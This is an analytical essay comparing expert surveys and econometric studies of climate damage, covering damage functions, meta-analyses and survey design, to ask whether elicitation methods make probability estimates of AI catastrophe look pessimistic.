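# Expert elicitation and econometric estimates of climate damage: does the method predict how pessimistic AI risk estimates are?

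## Two ways of putting a number on a future harm

Governments usually want a number when they weigh harms that have not happened yet. One way to get it is to measure a cause's past effects and project the relation forward. Another is to ask experts. Climate economists have used both methods to estimate much the same quantity, the income the world would lose at a given level of warming. In *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, Tol (2024) sorted 39 studies by method and found that expert surveys were the most pessimistic and statistical studies the most optimistic. "Pessimistic" here means only that an estimate of harm is high, and a high estimate may still be right.

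Researchers and forecasters also publish probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, and nearly all of these figures come from judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have only their own sense of the odds, because they lack both a set of similar past events and an agreed theory. By contrast, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and estimates of asteroid strikes can use a physical model and a record of smaller impacts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise says that analysts turn to experts because there are no historical data on new capabilities and new kinds of failure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, say this reliance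 on experts is growing because tests of AI systems often miss many of the factors that create risk outside the laboratory.

If surveys overestimate harm wherever we can check them against data, then AI risk estimates, which we can't check this way, might also be too high.

We can infer something about AI risk estimates from the gap between expert and econometric estimates of climate damage only if asking experts for a number causes that gap. People asked to put a number on a frightening prospect may tend to give a large one, and that habit could well carry over from climate to AI. But the gap might equally come from what the regressions omit. Casey, Fried and Goode (2022), in *Projecting the Impact of Rising Temperatures*, point out that regressions of income on temperature leave out sea-level rise and natural disasters. An expert who includes them would give a larger figure than the regression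 without exaggerating, and we would learn nothing from it about how people judge AI.

### Asking and measuring

Expert elicitation means asking selected people for numerical judgements by a set procedure and combining the answers. Suppose a researcher asks five economists how much lower world income would be at 3°C of warming, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 percent. The researcher might report the median, or middle answer, of 3 percent. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes experts giving "carefully reasoned judgments", often as probability distributions rather than single figures, which also show how unsure each expert is. He warns against treating elicitation as a cheap replacement for research.

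An econometric estimate comes from regression on observed economic and climate data. Suppose an economist compares average temperature and income across 500 regions and finds that, after adjusting for schooling and distance from the coast, income is 1 percent lower for each additional 1°C. If the relation is linear and holds in future, 3°C of warming would lower income by 3 percent.

This example is a cross-sectional study, which infers the effect of climate by comparing warm places with cool ones. As Tol explains, the economist doesn't have to guess how people adapt, because people in warm places already have. But warm and cool places differ in many other ways, and a cool region that heats up may not come to resemble one that was always hot. A panel study follows the same places over time to see whether each earns less in its hotter years. This removes the lasting differences between places,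 but it measures the response to weather rather than climate, so it can miss slow adaptations, such as a farmer replanting an orchard over thirty years of hot summers.

Expert elicitation and econometric estimation are not fully independent. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and an economist who answers a survey on climate damage may well have the published regressions in mind.

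Two other methods of estimating climate damage fall between the survey and the regression. In the older one, enumeration, a researcher estimates each kind of harm in its own units (such as land lost to the sea or deaths from heat), multiplies each by a price and adds up the sectors. Tol considers the sum a poor approximation of the loss of welfare, because it ignores changes in prices and the effects of one sector on another, as when scarcer water hurts farming. The other method uses a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates all the markets in an economy together. If land yields less, farmers in the model use more fertiliser and labour, and prices and trade change. Because these models are based on national accounts, they leave out direct harm to health and nature.

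### From warming to lost income

Most of these studies end in a damage function, a formula that gives the percentage loss of income or welfare at each level of global warming. A common form is

D = aT²

where D is the loss in percent, T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times, and a is a number that sets the scale. Tol fitted this formula to the published estimates and obtained a value for a of about 0.17. At 3°C that gives 0.17 × 9, or about 1.5 percent of income. At 1.5°C the loss is about 0.4 percent, since halving the warming divides the damage by four. The comparison is between one economy with the warming and the same economy without it: at 3°C the average person would feel as if she had lost 1.5 percent of her income.

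Damage doesn't have to rise with the square of warming. Tol also fitted a straight line, D = 0.79T, to the same estimates. It gives 2.4 percent at 3°C, so the choice of formula alone raises the result by more than half.

It is harder to determine whether the loss stays the same size or grows. Casey and colleagues distinguish the two cases by considering a single, permanent rise in temperature. Under a level effect, output ends on a lower path but returns to its old growth rate. Under a growth effect, the growth rate stays lower, so losses accumulate for as long as the higher temperature lasts.

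Suppose an economy with an output of 100 would grow by 2 percent a year without warming, and warming reduces its output by 1 percent in the first year. Nobody could tell from that year alone whether this is a level effect or a growth effect. If it is a level effect, output stays 1 percent below what it would have been, and after fifty years it is about 266 instead of 269. If it is a growth effect, the economy grows by 1 percent a year instead of 2, and after fifty years output is only 164, a loss of 39 percent.

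| Years after the warming | Loss under a level effect | Loss under a growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |

The illustration leaves out investment, which makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. A poorer economy invests less, so its stock of machines and buildings falls behind and growth slows for some years, even when the underlying effect is only on the level. Casey and colleagues give this as a reason why the two are so hard to distinguish in yearly data on income and temperature. According to Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2024), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, disagreement over which case is correct makes prominent estimates of climate damage differ by a factor of about ten.

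The damage function also feeds into the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne emitted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), calculates this value in four steps. It projects population, income and emissions, uses a climate model to turn the emissions into warming, uses damage functions to turn the warming into losses, and discounts future losses to a present value, so that a dollar lost in a century counts for less than a dollar lost today. One extra tonne adds only a tiny fraction of a degree, so the harm it does depends on the slope of the damage function. With D = 0.17T², the slope is 0.34T, so at 3°C a further degree costs about 1 percent of income.

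Two economists can therefore agree on the damage function and still publish very different social costs of carbon, because they discount differently or expect different emissions. Published estimates also use different units, with the EPA reporting the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide and Tol per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $100 per tonne of carbon equals about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

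### What a question about AI catastrophe asks for

A damage function gives the size of a loss, whereas in questions about AI catastrophe the size is fixed and respondents estimate the probability of such an event by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. With a population of about eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. AI extinction, the death of everyone, is a narrower event, so an estimate for one cannot be used for the other.

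The institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts. It also asks for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated scenario, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. To compare these with an ordinary forecast, a reader has to weight the forecast for each scenario by that scenario's probability and add the results. For example, if a forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent if progress is slow and 11 percent if it is fast, and gives fast progress a 20 percent chance, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11, or 3 percent. A headline that quoted only the 11 percent would overstate her estimate nearly fourfold.

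### Five differences that can pass for an effect of method

Two estimates can disagree because of who produced them, the quantity asked for, the format of the answers, how the answers were averaged, or which estimate was chosen for comparison. Any of these can be mistaken for an effect of method.

Readers can easily mistake the effect of other differences between two studies for an effect of method. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The audience's answers differed widely from the researchers'. The likely reasons given in the paper include a self-selected audience, an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", answer bands where the earlier survey took any number, and a gap of more than two years in which AI had advanced. Both studies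 were surveys, but if one had been a regression, a reader might have attributed the whole difference to method.

If specialists in climate policy answer the surveys and general economists run the regressions, a gap between the two sets of estimates may come from differences between these groups of economists rather than between the methods. One could check by asking the economists who ran the regressions for their own best guess. If they gave a figure well above their published results, the difference in people would no longer explain much of the gap.

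Similar terms can refer to quite different quantities. Tol (2022), in the preprint of the same meta-analysis, notes that spending on coastal defences counts towards output, because it is economic activity, but against welfare, because people would rather not need the defences. The same expert should therefore estimate a smaller loss of output than of welfare. The AI surveys have wider gaps of this kind. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version set a limit of a hundred years and the others set none; one of the versions without a limit counted only cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute sets its threshold for catastrophe at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, while *Prioritization of Risks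 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as its example of catastrophic harm. The first death threshold is about 800 times the second.

The answer format can change an estimate even when the quantity being estimated stays the same. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes how people who must divide probability among several categories tend to spread it too evenly. If one unlikely category is split into two, the pair tends to receive more probability than the single category would have. Order also matters, because the first number a question mentions acts as an anchor, and later answers stay too close to it. A wording effect is a change in answers caused by the phrasing of a question or the scale on which people answer it. Regressions have no respondents to anchor, but a wording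 effect is a flaw of a particular questionnaire rather than of elicitation in general, since another questionnaire may push answers the other way.

The survey's author then has to combine the answers. The five economists who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 percent have a median of 3 and a mean of 6, so the author can double the result by reporting the mean instead of the median. The gap can be even wider when most of the probabilities are small. If five forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 1, 5 and 50 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is above 11. O'Hagan also distinguishes pooling by formula, which doesn't require the experts to meet, from discussion that ends in a joint judgement. Discussion lets experts share what they know, but a forceful member can pull the group towards her own view.

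Whether an estimate looks pessimistic depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a survey of economists produces an estimated loss of 6 percent fifty years after the warming in the example above. That estimate looks too pessimistic compared with the 1 percent loss from the level effect, but too optimistic compared with the 39 percent loss from the growth effect. Both of those figures could come from regressions on the same countries and years. There are no such regressions for AI catastrophe, so anyone who calls a forecast high has to say which other forecast they are comparing it with.

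## The gap between methods in climate damage studies

The claim that surveys of experts give higher estimates of climate damage than regressions do rests mainly on one collection of studies. Tol gathered 69 estimates from 39 studies of how much welfare would be lost or gained at a given level of global warming. He classifies fifteen of the studies as enumerative, twelve as econometric, eight as equilibrium models and only four as surveys.

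Tol fitted eight formulas to these estimates, including a straight line and a quadratic. He adjusted each to make its squared distance from the published estimates as small as possible. Every study had the same total weight, so a paper with nine estimates counted no more than a paper with one. For the whole collection, he averaged the formulas, giving more weight to those that fitted better. Splitting the collection by method left too few estimates for such an average, so he kept only the best-fitting formula for each method.

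The survey curve showed the largest losses and the econometric curve the smallest. The individual estimates follow much the same order at similar levels of warming. Three of the survey estimates put the loss from 3°C of warming at 3.6, 8.5 and 9.2 percent of income, and another puts the loss from 2.5°C at 5.2 percent. The econometric estimates for warming between 2.5 and 3.7°C range from a gain of 0.1 percent to a loss of 5.1 percent.

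Four surveys are very few to support a conclusion about surveys in general. Two date from the mid-1990s, when in Tol's view nobody could yet reasonably claim expertise on the subject, and Howard and Sylvan ran both of the others. The uncertainty is also large. Tol's standard deviation on the unfavourable side grows by about 1.45 percent of income for each degree of warming, so at 3°C it exceeds 4 percent, more than the central loss. He reports no statistically significant differences between methods below 4°C.

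### How the choice of curve widens the gap

The gap looks far larger in dollars than in percentages of income. Tol calculated a social cost of carbon from the best-fitting curve for each method, using the same emissions, climate response and discount rate throughout. The cost was $87 per tonne of carbon for the surveys and $1 for the econometric studies. In the preprint, Tol also gives $57 for enumeration and $6 for equilibrium models. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, the survey figure is about $24 and the econometric one about 27 cents.

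Much of this 87-fold difference comes from the shapes of the curves. The surveys were best fit by a straight line, which means each degree of warming does the same harm. The econometric studies were best fit by an exponential curve, which stays close to zero until the world is very hot. Discounting shrinks harm in the distant future, so a straight line produces a higher social cost of carbon than an exponential curve, even from identical data. When Tol fitted both to all 69 estimates, the line gave $30 and the exponential curve $3.

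The exponential curve fits the econometric estimates barely better than the alternatives. According to the preprint's appendix, it had a relative likelihood of 14.3 percent, and the worst of the eight formulas had 10.4 percent. An equal fit would have given each 12.5 percent. A line that bends downwards at very high temperatures also had 14.3 percent, and it gives a social cost of $30 when fitted to all 69 estimates. A tiny change in the data could therefore have led Tol to choose a different curve for the econometric group, and perhaps to report a much higher figure.

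Tol's main table allows a comparison of the methods without this problem. It lists a social cost for every estimate, always calculated on the assumption that damage rises with the square of warming. Averaging these figures within each study, and then across the studies in each group, gives $118 for the surveys and $116 for the econometric studies.

| Method | Studies | Best-fitting curve | Social cost from that curve | Mean, same quadratic for all | Median, same quadratic for all |
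|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | 4 | Straight line | $87 | $118 | $135 |
| Enumeration | 15 | Line with a bend | $57 | $15 | $37 |
| Equilibrium models | 8 | Seventh-power curve | $6 | $30 | $26 |
| Econometric studies | 12 | Exponential | $1 | $116 | $30 |

*Dollars of 2010 per tonne of carbon.*

Three studies are the main reason the econometric average is so high. They estimate losses of roughly 1.4 to 3.8 percent at only 1°C of warming, and a quadratic damage function makes the loss at 3°C nine times as large. Without them, the mean drops to about $25. Tol is wary of these studies because their samples contain far less than 1°C of warming, so even the 1°C estimates may extrapolate too far from the data.

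Judged by the median, which depends less on a few extreme studies, a typical survey estimate in Tol's collection is four or five times as large as a typical econometric one. The factor of 87 comes mostly from fitting different curves to small groups of studies.

### What counts as econometric

Even the smaller gap depends on which studies are counted as econometric. Three of the twelve come from work associated with the economist Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, in which researchers model an economy spread across many locations and let people and capital move as the climate changes. Tol notes that these models assume unrestricted movement. In the version by Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg, the world gains 5.1 percent at 4.6°C of warming, with the benefits in manufacturing, but loses 4.9 percent at 9.3°C and 79 percent at 16.7°C.

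A regression on past data cannot draw on observations of a world 16.7°C warmer, and these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about migration. The slides for Howard and Sterner's (2026) rival synthesis, *Methodology Matters*, list such spatial models with the equilibrium models. Removing the three papers from Tol's econometric group would raise its median social cost from about $30 to about $60 per tonne of carbon, and its mean to about $148, above the mean for the surveys.

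Newell and colleagues estimated how weather affects the economy and reported nine projections for 4.3°C, from a gain of 5.6 percent to a loss of 2.2 percent. Tol grouped these projections with the studies of climate, largely because the paper gave no coefficients he could use in his separate analysis of weather and growth.

That separate analysis contains most of the panel studies, and its results differ greatly from the econometric curve. Seven of the studies relate a country's growth rate to its temperature, which implies a growth effect. Their estimates of the social cost of carbon range from minus $171 to $539 per tonne, with a combined estimate of $218. Together, they imply that world output in 2100 would be 36 percent smaller after 4.3°C of warming than without it. If Tol had used these seven studies as his econometric group, regressions would have been the most pessimistic method,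 with a social cost two and a half times that of the surveys.

Four other panel studies relate growth to the *change* in temperature, so the slowdown ends when warming ends. Combined, they give a social cost of $17 and an output loss of 1.6 percent under the same 4.3°C of warming.

| Tol's grouping | Social cost per tonne of carbon | Output loss in 2100 at 4.3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Panel studies, growth depends on temperature | $218 | 36% |
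| Panel studies, growth depends on change in temperature | $17 | 1.6% |

Tol keeps the panel studies apart for three reasons. They measure the response to weather, they concern output while the other studies concern welfare, and he argues that a lasting effect of temperature on growth conflicts with the theory of economic growth. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the 36 percent figure, but they only justify preferring some regressions to others. His ranking still compares surveys with a selected group of econometric studies. The two groups of panel studies differ from each other by a factor of thirteen in social cost, far more than the surveys differ from the median econometric study.

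### Harms that the totals leave out

Most published totals cover only some of the harms that an expert might have in mind. Nine studies in Tol's collection break their totals down by sector, and none covers every sector. Tol filled each gap with the average from the studies that covered that sector. At 2.5°C of warming, this raised the average loss from 1.58 to 2.71 percent of income, an increase of 72 percent. The increase was smallest for his own 1995 study, at 49 percent, while the total in one equilibrium study more than tripled.

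The correction is rough. The largest item in the completed table is the effect of heat on workers' productivity, at 0.64 percent of income. Only two of the nine studies appear to supply a figure for it, and their figures, 0.30 and 0.99 percent, differ by a factor of three. The correction gives the other seven studies the average of those two.

Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) faced the same problem in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* and added 25 percent, which they call a judgemental adjustment. They warn that most studies quantify non-market harms poorly, if at all, which suggests that neither 25 nor 72 percent is precise. Both corrections also add expert judgement to a total that readers might take for a measurement.

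All nine studies use enumeration or equilibrium models, so the 72 percent can't simply be applied to regressions. But Tol's completed table indicates how much a regression on output might miss. Market effects make up 54 percent of the total, and the other 46 percent affects welfare directly, for instance through health or the loss of ecosystems. If those shares are right, a regression that captured every market effect and nothing else would find just over half of the harm. An expert who fully accepted that regression but was estimating the loss of welfare should give a figure about 1.85 times as large.

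Adjusting for missing sectors closes only part of the gap. Raising Tol's fitted losses at 3°C by 72 percent takes the quadratic estimate from 1.5 to 2.6 percent and the linear estimate from 2.4 to 4.1 percent. The lowest survey estimate, 3.6 percent, falls between the two adjusted figures, but the two recent surveys, at 8.5 and 9.2 percent, are still more than twice as high as either. Experts could reach such figures by expecting catastrophes or lasting damage to growth, which these sectoral tables largely leave out. Tol accepts that his estimates appear too low but doubts that the true losses are much larger, because that would mean over forty years of research had missed the most important effects.

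### Comparing studies that cover the same harms

A regression across studies can separate the effect of a study's method from the effect of what the study includes. In *Methodology Matters*, Howard and Sterner (2025) ran such a regression on a new collection of 105 estimates from 38 studies, up from 26 estimates from 20 studies in their earlier synthesis. They dropped duplicates and studies they judged to be low quality, and weighted each estimate by its precision.

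Their preferred equation, which Howard and Sterner set out in the slides, is

D = 0.622·T^1.5 + 1.775·cat·T^1.5 + 1.997·growth·T

where D and T are again the percentage loss and the warming. The variables *cat* and *growth* work as switches. The first is 1 for an estimate that includes catastrophic harm, and the second is 1 for an estimate in which warming affects economic growth. Each is otherwise 0.

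At 3°C of warming, T^1.5 is about 5.2. Without growth effects or catastrophic harm, the loss is 0.622 × 5.2, or 3.2 percent. Growth effects add 1.997 × 3, or 6.0 percentage points, for a total of 9.2 percent. Catastrophic harm adds 9.2 points, so the loss is 12.5 percent with catastrophic harm alone and 18.5 percent with both.

The growth term depended heavily on a study by Kotz and colleagues that *Nature* later retracted. When Howard and Sterner replaced it with a corrected analysis by other researchers, the growth coefficient fell from 1.997 to 1.045, while the first coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.622 to 0.614. The loss at 3°C with growth effects is then 3.2 + 3.1 = 6.3 percent.

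| Harms included at 3°C | With the Kotz study | With the Kotz study replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Neither growth effects nor catastrophes | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Growth effects | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Catastrophes | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Both | 18.5% | 16.0% |

Three other ways of handling the correction, which add another study or drop an older one, give losses of between 6.3 and 7.4 percent with growth effects. In *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change*, published in The Regulatory Review, Howard and his colleague Al McGartland also put the loss at 7 percent when they exclude the retracted paper.

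Only the first coefficient is statistically secure. Its standard error of 0.265 gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 6 percent at 3°C. After the replacement, the growth coefficient has a standard error of 1.115, which is larger than the coefficient itself. The same is true of the catastrophe coefficient in the original equation (1.858 against 1.775). The 3.2 percent therefore has some support from the data as a whole, but the much larger totals depend on terms that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

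Howard and Sterner then tested whether a study's method still mattered after accounting for warming, growth effects and catastrophes. They found significantly higher damages in both surveys and panel studies. The panel result surprised them because their equation already had a term for growth. The findings partly support Tol's, since surveys do come out high among comparable studies. But they contradict any general rule that expert surveys give larger estimates than regressions, because panel studies, one of the main kinds of regression, also come out high.

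Cross-sectional studies, the other main kind, give estimates 2.6 points lower in the preferred equation. The standard error is 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two syntheses also come from people with a stake in the answer. Howard ran two of the four surveys in Tol's collection, and Tol wrote some of the lower estimates, including one of a 2.3 percent gain at 1°C. Still, the survey answers do not seem to drive Howard and Sterner's main result. They found it robust to dropping each method in turn from the preferred regression, and they credit this to their controls for what each study includes.

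Expert judgement does, however, enter their single best estimate, a loss of between 7.1 and 12.6 percent at 3°C. They had to decide how much weight to give growth effects and catastrophes, and they used probabilities from a separate study of the social cost of carbon, 60 percent for growth effects and 62 percent for tipping points (abrupt, hard-to-reverse changes in the climate system). With the broader definition of catastrophe, the loss is 3.2 + 0.62 × 9.2 + 0.60 × 6.0, or about 12.6 percent. The narrower definition counts only damage from tipping points and gives 7.1 percent. Both figures predate the replacement of the Kotz study.

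### Why other reviews find smaller losses

Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus reached much lower figures in their 2024 update of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Howard and Sterner report the update's losses at 3°C as 1.6 percent without catastrophes, or 2.1 percent after an adjustment for missing harms. With catastrophes included, they report 3.1 percent in the preferred version and 9.0 percent in an alternative. The 1.6 percent figure is half of Howard and Sterner's own 3.2 percent, although both teams summarised studies of the same subject.

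Howard and Sterner attribute the difference to the choice and weighting of studies, and to their own use of controls for what each study covers. To see why controls matter, suppose five studies leave out catastrophes and each finds a loss of 2 percent, while a sixth includes them and finds 12 percent. The plain average is 3.7 percent, which is too high for the loss without catastrophes and far too low for the loss with them. A regression with a control would give separate estimates of 2 and 12 percent, but the higher estimate would depend on a single study.

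An earlier pair of reviews diverged in the same way. Nordhaus and Moffat used 36 estimates from 27 studies and found a loss of 1.63 percent at 3°C, or 2.04 percent with their 25 percent addition. They weighted the estimates by their own judgement of quality and independence, and gave nearly half of them a weight of a tenth or less. Studies that infer climate damage from people's reported happiness were among those they marked down. The weights made little difference to their result.

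Howard and Sterner (2017) argued in *Few and Not So Far Between* that earlier reviews included duplicate estimates and failed to account for differences between studies. In his Nobel lecture paper, Nordhaus used their higher damage function alongside his own to show how uncertain the damages were. The EPA adopted a version of their function in its 2023 report.

*Between Two Worlds* (2022) combines the data behind both 2017 reviews and applies Nordhaus's quality weights. It estimates that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 7 to 10 percent, depending on whether catastrophes and effects on productivity are included. Other weighting rules widen the range to 7 to 16 percent. The paper describes the disagreement over how much weight each study deserves as unresolved.

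### Disputes over the numbers themselves

Reviewers also disagree about what individual studies found. Nordhaus and Moffat tried to reproduce the estimates in Tol's reviews, and judged 7 of the 14 in his 2009 article and 10 of the 21 in his revised 2014 article wrong or impossible to replicate. Most of these problems arose because the original papers gave no clear figure for the whole world, so a reviewer had to construct one from regional results. Others were mistakes, such as a loss entered as a gain.

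Tol's 2009 article gave the loss in Nordhaus's survey of experts as 4.8 percent at 3°C. His 2014 version corrected this to 3.6 percent, which Nordhaus and Moffat confirm. For the same survey at 6°C, however, they report a loss of 10.4 percent, while Tol lists 6.7 percent. When a method has only four studies, differences of this size can shift its curve noticeably.

Tol sent Nordhaus and Moffat corrections to some of his earlier figures, but he calls their weights arbitrary. He is harsher about Howard and Sterner's 2017 review. In his view, they misread some papers, counted some estimates twice and added others that do not exist. For example, he says they attribute a loss of 11.5 percent at 3°C to a 1995 paper by Meyer and Cooper that does not contain that number. He also objects that they used six papers on the social cost of carbon that offered no new estimate of total damage, while ignoring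 about 140 similar papers.

Howard and Sterner have an answer to some of these charges. They explain that they recalculated the Meyer and Cooper figure because the original valued lives and other losses everywhere at rich-country rates. Tol also accuses them of dropping three studies as duplicates, two of which infer climate damage from people's reported happiness. Howard and Sterner say they excluded all three because the studies measure the compensation people would need for a changed climate, rather than what people would pay to avoid the change. Tol's objection to the six papers is stronger, since a paper that reuses an old damage function adds no new evidence about damage.

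Tol's new table also contains a sign error. It lists the result of a 2009 regression by Horowitz as a gain of 3.8 percent at 1°C, but Tol treats it as a large loss in his text. The social cost beside it, $587, is the highest of all 69, so the calculation seems to have used the right sign.

Reviews disagree widely about the result of one of the two happiness studies, by Maddison and Rehdanz. Tol's 2014 review gave it as a loss of 11.5 percent at 3.2°C, and his 2024 review gives 5.1 percent at the same warming. Nordhaus and Moffat calculated a loss of 17.8 percent at 4°C from the paper's national results. Tol classes the study as econometric, and Nordhaus and Moffat's figure for it is higher than the 16.1 percent that Howard and Sylvan's survey of economists gave for 5°C.

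## How experts were surveyed on climate damage

Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan, who ran the two recent surveys in Tol's collection, work at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University School of Law.

### What Howard and Sylvan asked

For the larger of their surveys, reported in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), Howard and Sylvan invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in 45 leading journals since 1994, and 738 (34 percent) took part. Most participants skipped the question about damage, which took more work than the multiple-choice questions before it. Between 276 and 301 people answered it, depending on the level of warming, or about 13 percent of those invited. Economists who replied after a reminder gave much the same answers as those who replied at once. This is mildly reassuring, but those who never replied may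 differ from those who replied late.

The damage question described one path of warming, from 1.2°C in 2025 to 7°C in 2220, with the pace of warming and the size of the world economy at each date. For each date, respondents first estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles for the loss of world GDP. They were to see a 5 percent chance of a loss smaller than the first figure and a 5 percent chance of a loss larger than the second. Howard and Sylvan asked for the median last so that respondents would not anchor their range on their best guess. The questionnaire called the range a "95th percent confidence interval", although it covers only 90 percent, so some respondents may have given a wider range than the question required.

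Howard and Sylvan told respondents to count both market and non-market losses, and to allow for adaptation and its costs. But the question began by asking how warming would affect "global GDP", which leaves out most non-market harm. An economist who took "global GDP" literally would have given a smaller figure than one who followed the instructions.

| Warming | Year | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
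| 1.2°C | 2025 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 3°C | 2075 | 5% | 8.5% |
| 5°C | 2130 | 10% | 16.1% |
| 7°C | 2220 | 20% | 25.2% |

Before calculating these averages, Howard and Sylvan dropped the answers below the 5th percentile and above the 95th percentile of all responses. This lowered the mean at 3°C from 10.7 percent to 8.5 percent. Trimming at the 99th percentile instead gives a mean of 9.8 percent. The median is 5 percent in all three cases, probably because many respondents wrote exactly 5.

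Howard and Sylvan trimmed so heavily because of the answers for 2025. The survey ran in February 2021, so 2025 was only four years away, yet the looser rule would have left answers ranging from a gain of 2 percent to a loss of 45 percent. The stricter rule lowered the maximum loss to 18 percent, which Howard and Sylvan still compare to the Great Depression. They chose the stricter rule partly because it brought the near-term answers close to the range in the published literature. The survey is therefore less independent of that literature than it seems.

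Howard and Sylvan's 2015 survey used a similar method. In *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (2016), they put the survey's results into the DICE model, replacing both its damage function and its discount rate. The social cost of carbon rose more than tenfold in most scenarios, but the survey's damage estimates account for only part of that increase because the discount rate also changed.

Of the 1,103 experts invited to the 2015 survey, 365 took part. Their estimates of the damage from 3°C of warming had a mean of 9.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. By 2021 the mean had risen to 9.8 percent under the same trimming rule. Tol's list appears to show that economists had become slightly less worried, because it gives a 2021 mean of 8.5 percent, which was calculated with stricter trimming than the 2015 figure.

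### When to use the mean and when the median

Tol's table lists the means, but Howard and Sylvan prefer the medians. They compare both with the 2016 version of DICE, in which the loss at 3°C is 2.1 percent. The mean of 8.5 percent is about four times that loss, and the median of 5 percent is 2.4 times.

The mean is the better choice if each answer is a genuine forecast and the reader wants the expected loss. Suppose 90 of 100 economists expect a loss of 5 percent and the other ten expect 40 percent. The median is 5 percent, just as it would be if the ten had never replied. The mean is 8.5 percent. A government that thinks each economist is equally likely to be right should plan for an expected loss of 8.5 percent, because it sees a one in ten chance of a 40 percent loss.

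The median is safer if the extreme answers may be mistakes or expressions of alarm. Howard and Sylvan recommend it for their survey because the answers are heavily skewed and may reflect beliefs more than testable forecasts. The answer of a 45 percent loss by 2025 supports their recommendation, since it is hard to read as a considered forecast. Someone who misunderstood the question for 2025 probably misunderstood it for 2075 too, and a 45 percent loss by 2075 is much harder to recognise as an error.

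The mean of 8.5 percent is an average of the respondents' medians, so it isn't quite an expected loss. Their ranges were skewed toward higher losses, with an average 5th percentile of 3.5 percent and an average 95th percentile of 17.4 percent. A common rule of thumb estimates the expected value by weighting the median by 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles by 0.185 each. This gives about 9.2 percent, a small change compared with the difference between the mean and the median across respondents.

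The gap between surveys and other methods looks much smaller when medians are used. Adjusting Tol's fitted losses at 3°C for missing sectors gave 2.6 to 4.1 percent, and a survey estimate of 5 percent is about a fifth above the top of that range. M. J. Schauer's 1995 paper on the uncertain cost of greenhouse gases, one of the two older surveys in Tol's collection, gives a loss of 5.2 percent at 2.5°C. That corresponds to 6.2 percent at 3°C if damage rises in proportion to warming and 7.5 percent if it rises with the square of warming. Howard and Sylvan name small samples as a common weakness of the older surveys.

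### Pindyck's question about catastrophic losses

The climate survey closest in form to questions about AI catastrophe is in the economist Robert Pindyck's *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018). Respondents estimated the probability that climate change would reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, assuming that governments took no further steps to cut emissions.

Pindyck contacted 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change and received about 1,000 replies. He removed incomplete, nonsensical and outlying answers, which left 534, including 307 from climate scientists and 157 from economists. He then fitted several probability curves to these answers, and the three that fitted best all gave a chance of about 26 percent of losing 20 percent or more of world GDP.

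Pindyck's respondents were far more pessimistic than anything in Howard and Sylvan's 2021 results. The typical economist in Howard and Sylvan's survey saw a 5 percent chance that 3°C of warming would cost more than 10 percent of GDP in 2075. Pindyck's respondents saw about a 25 percent chance of a loss twice that size in 2066. The climate scientists in his sample explain little of this difference. On average, they put the most likely loss in 2066 at 12 percent, but the economists in his sample put it at 10 percent, which is twice the median in Howard and Sylvan's survey for a later date.

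The form of the question probably explains some of it. Pindyck's introduction asked whether the loss was likely to be only a few percent or more than 20 percent, which some economists would call "catastrophic", so respondents had 20 percent in mind before they gave any probability. His five thresholds also divide possible losses into six bands, two of them above 20 percent. A respondent who had no idea of the likely loss and spread her probability evenly across the bands would put a third of it on those two, not far from the 26 percent he found. O'Hagan describes how people tend to spread probability too evenly over categories. Howard and Sylvan asked for percentiles, so their respondents had no bands to spread probability over.

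Their earlier survey, from 2015, provides some support for this. In 2021, Howard and Sylvan reported that its respondents' median probability of losing 25 percent of GDP at 3°C was 10 percent, and the mean was 22 percent. A footnote gives a lower median of 5 percent and a lower mean of 9.2 percent from a later analysis of the same data. Even the 5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2021 survey, in which the typical respondent saw only a 5 percent chance of losing more than 10 percent of GDP.

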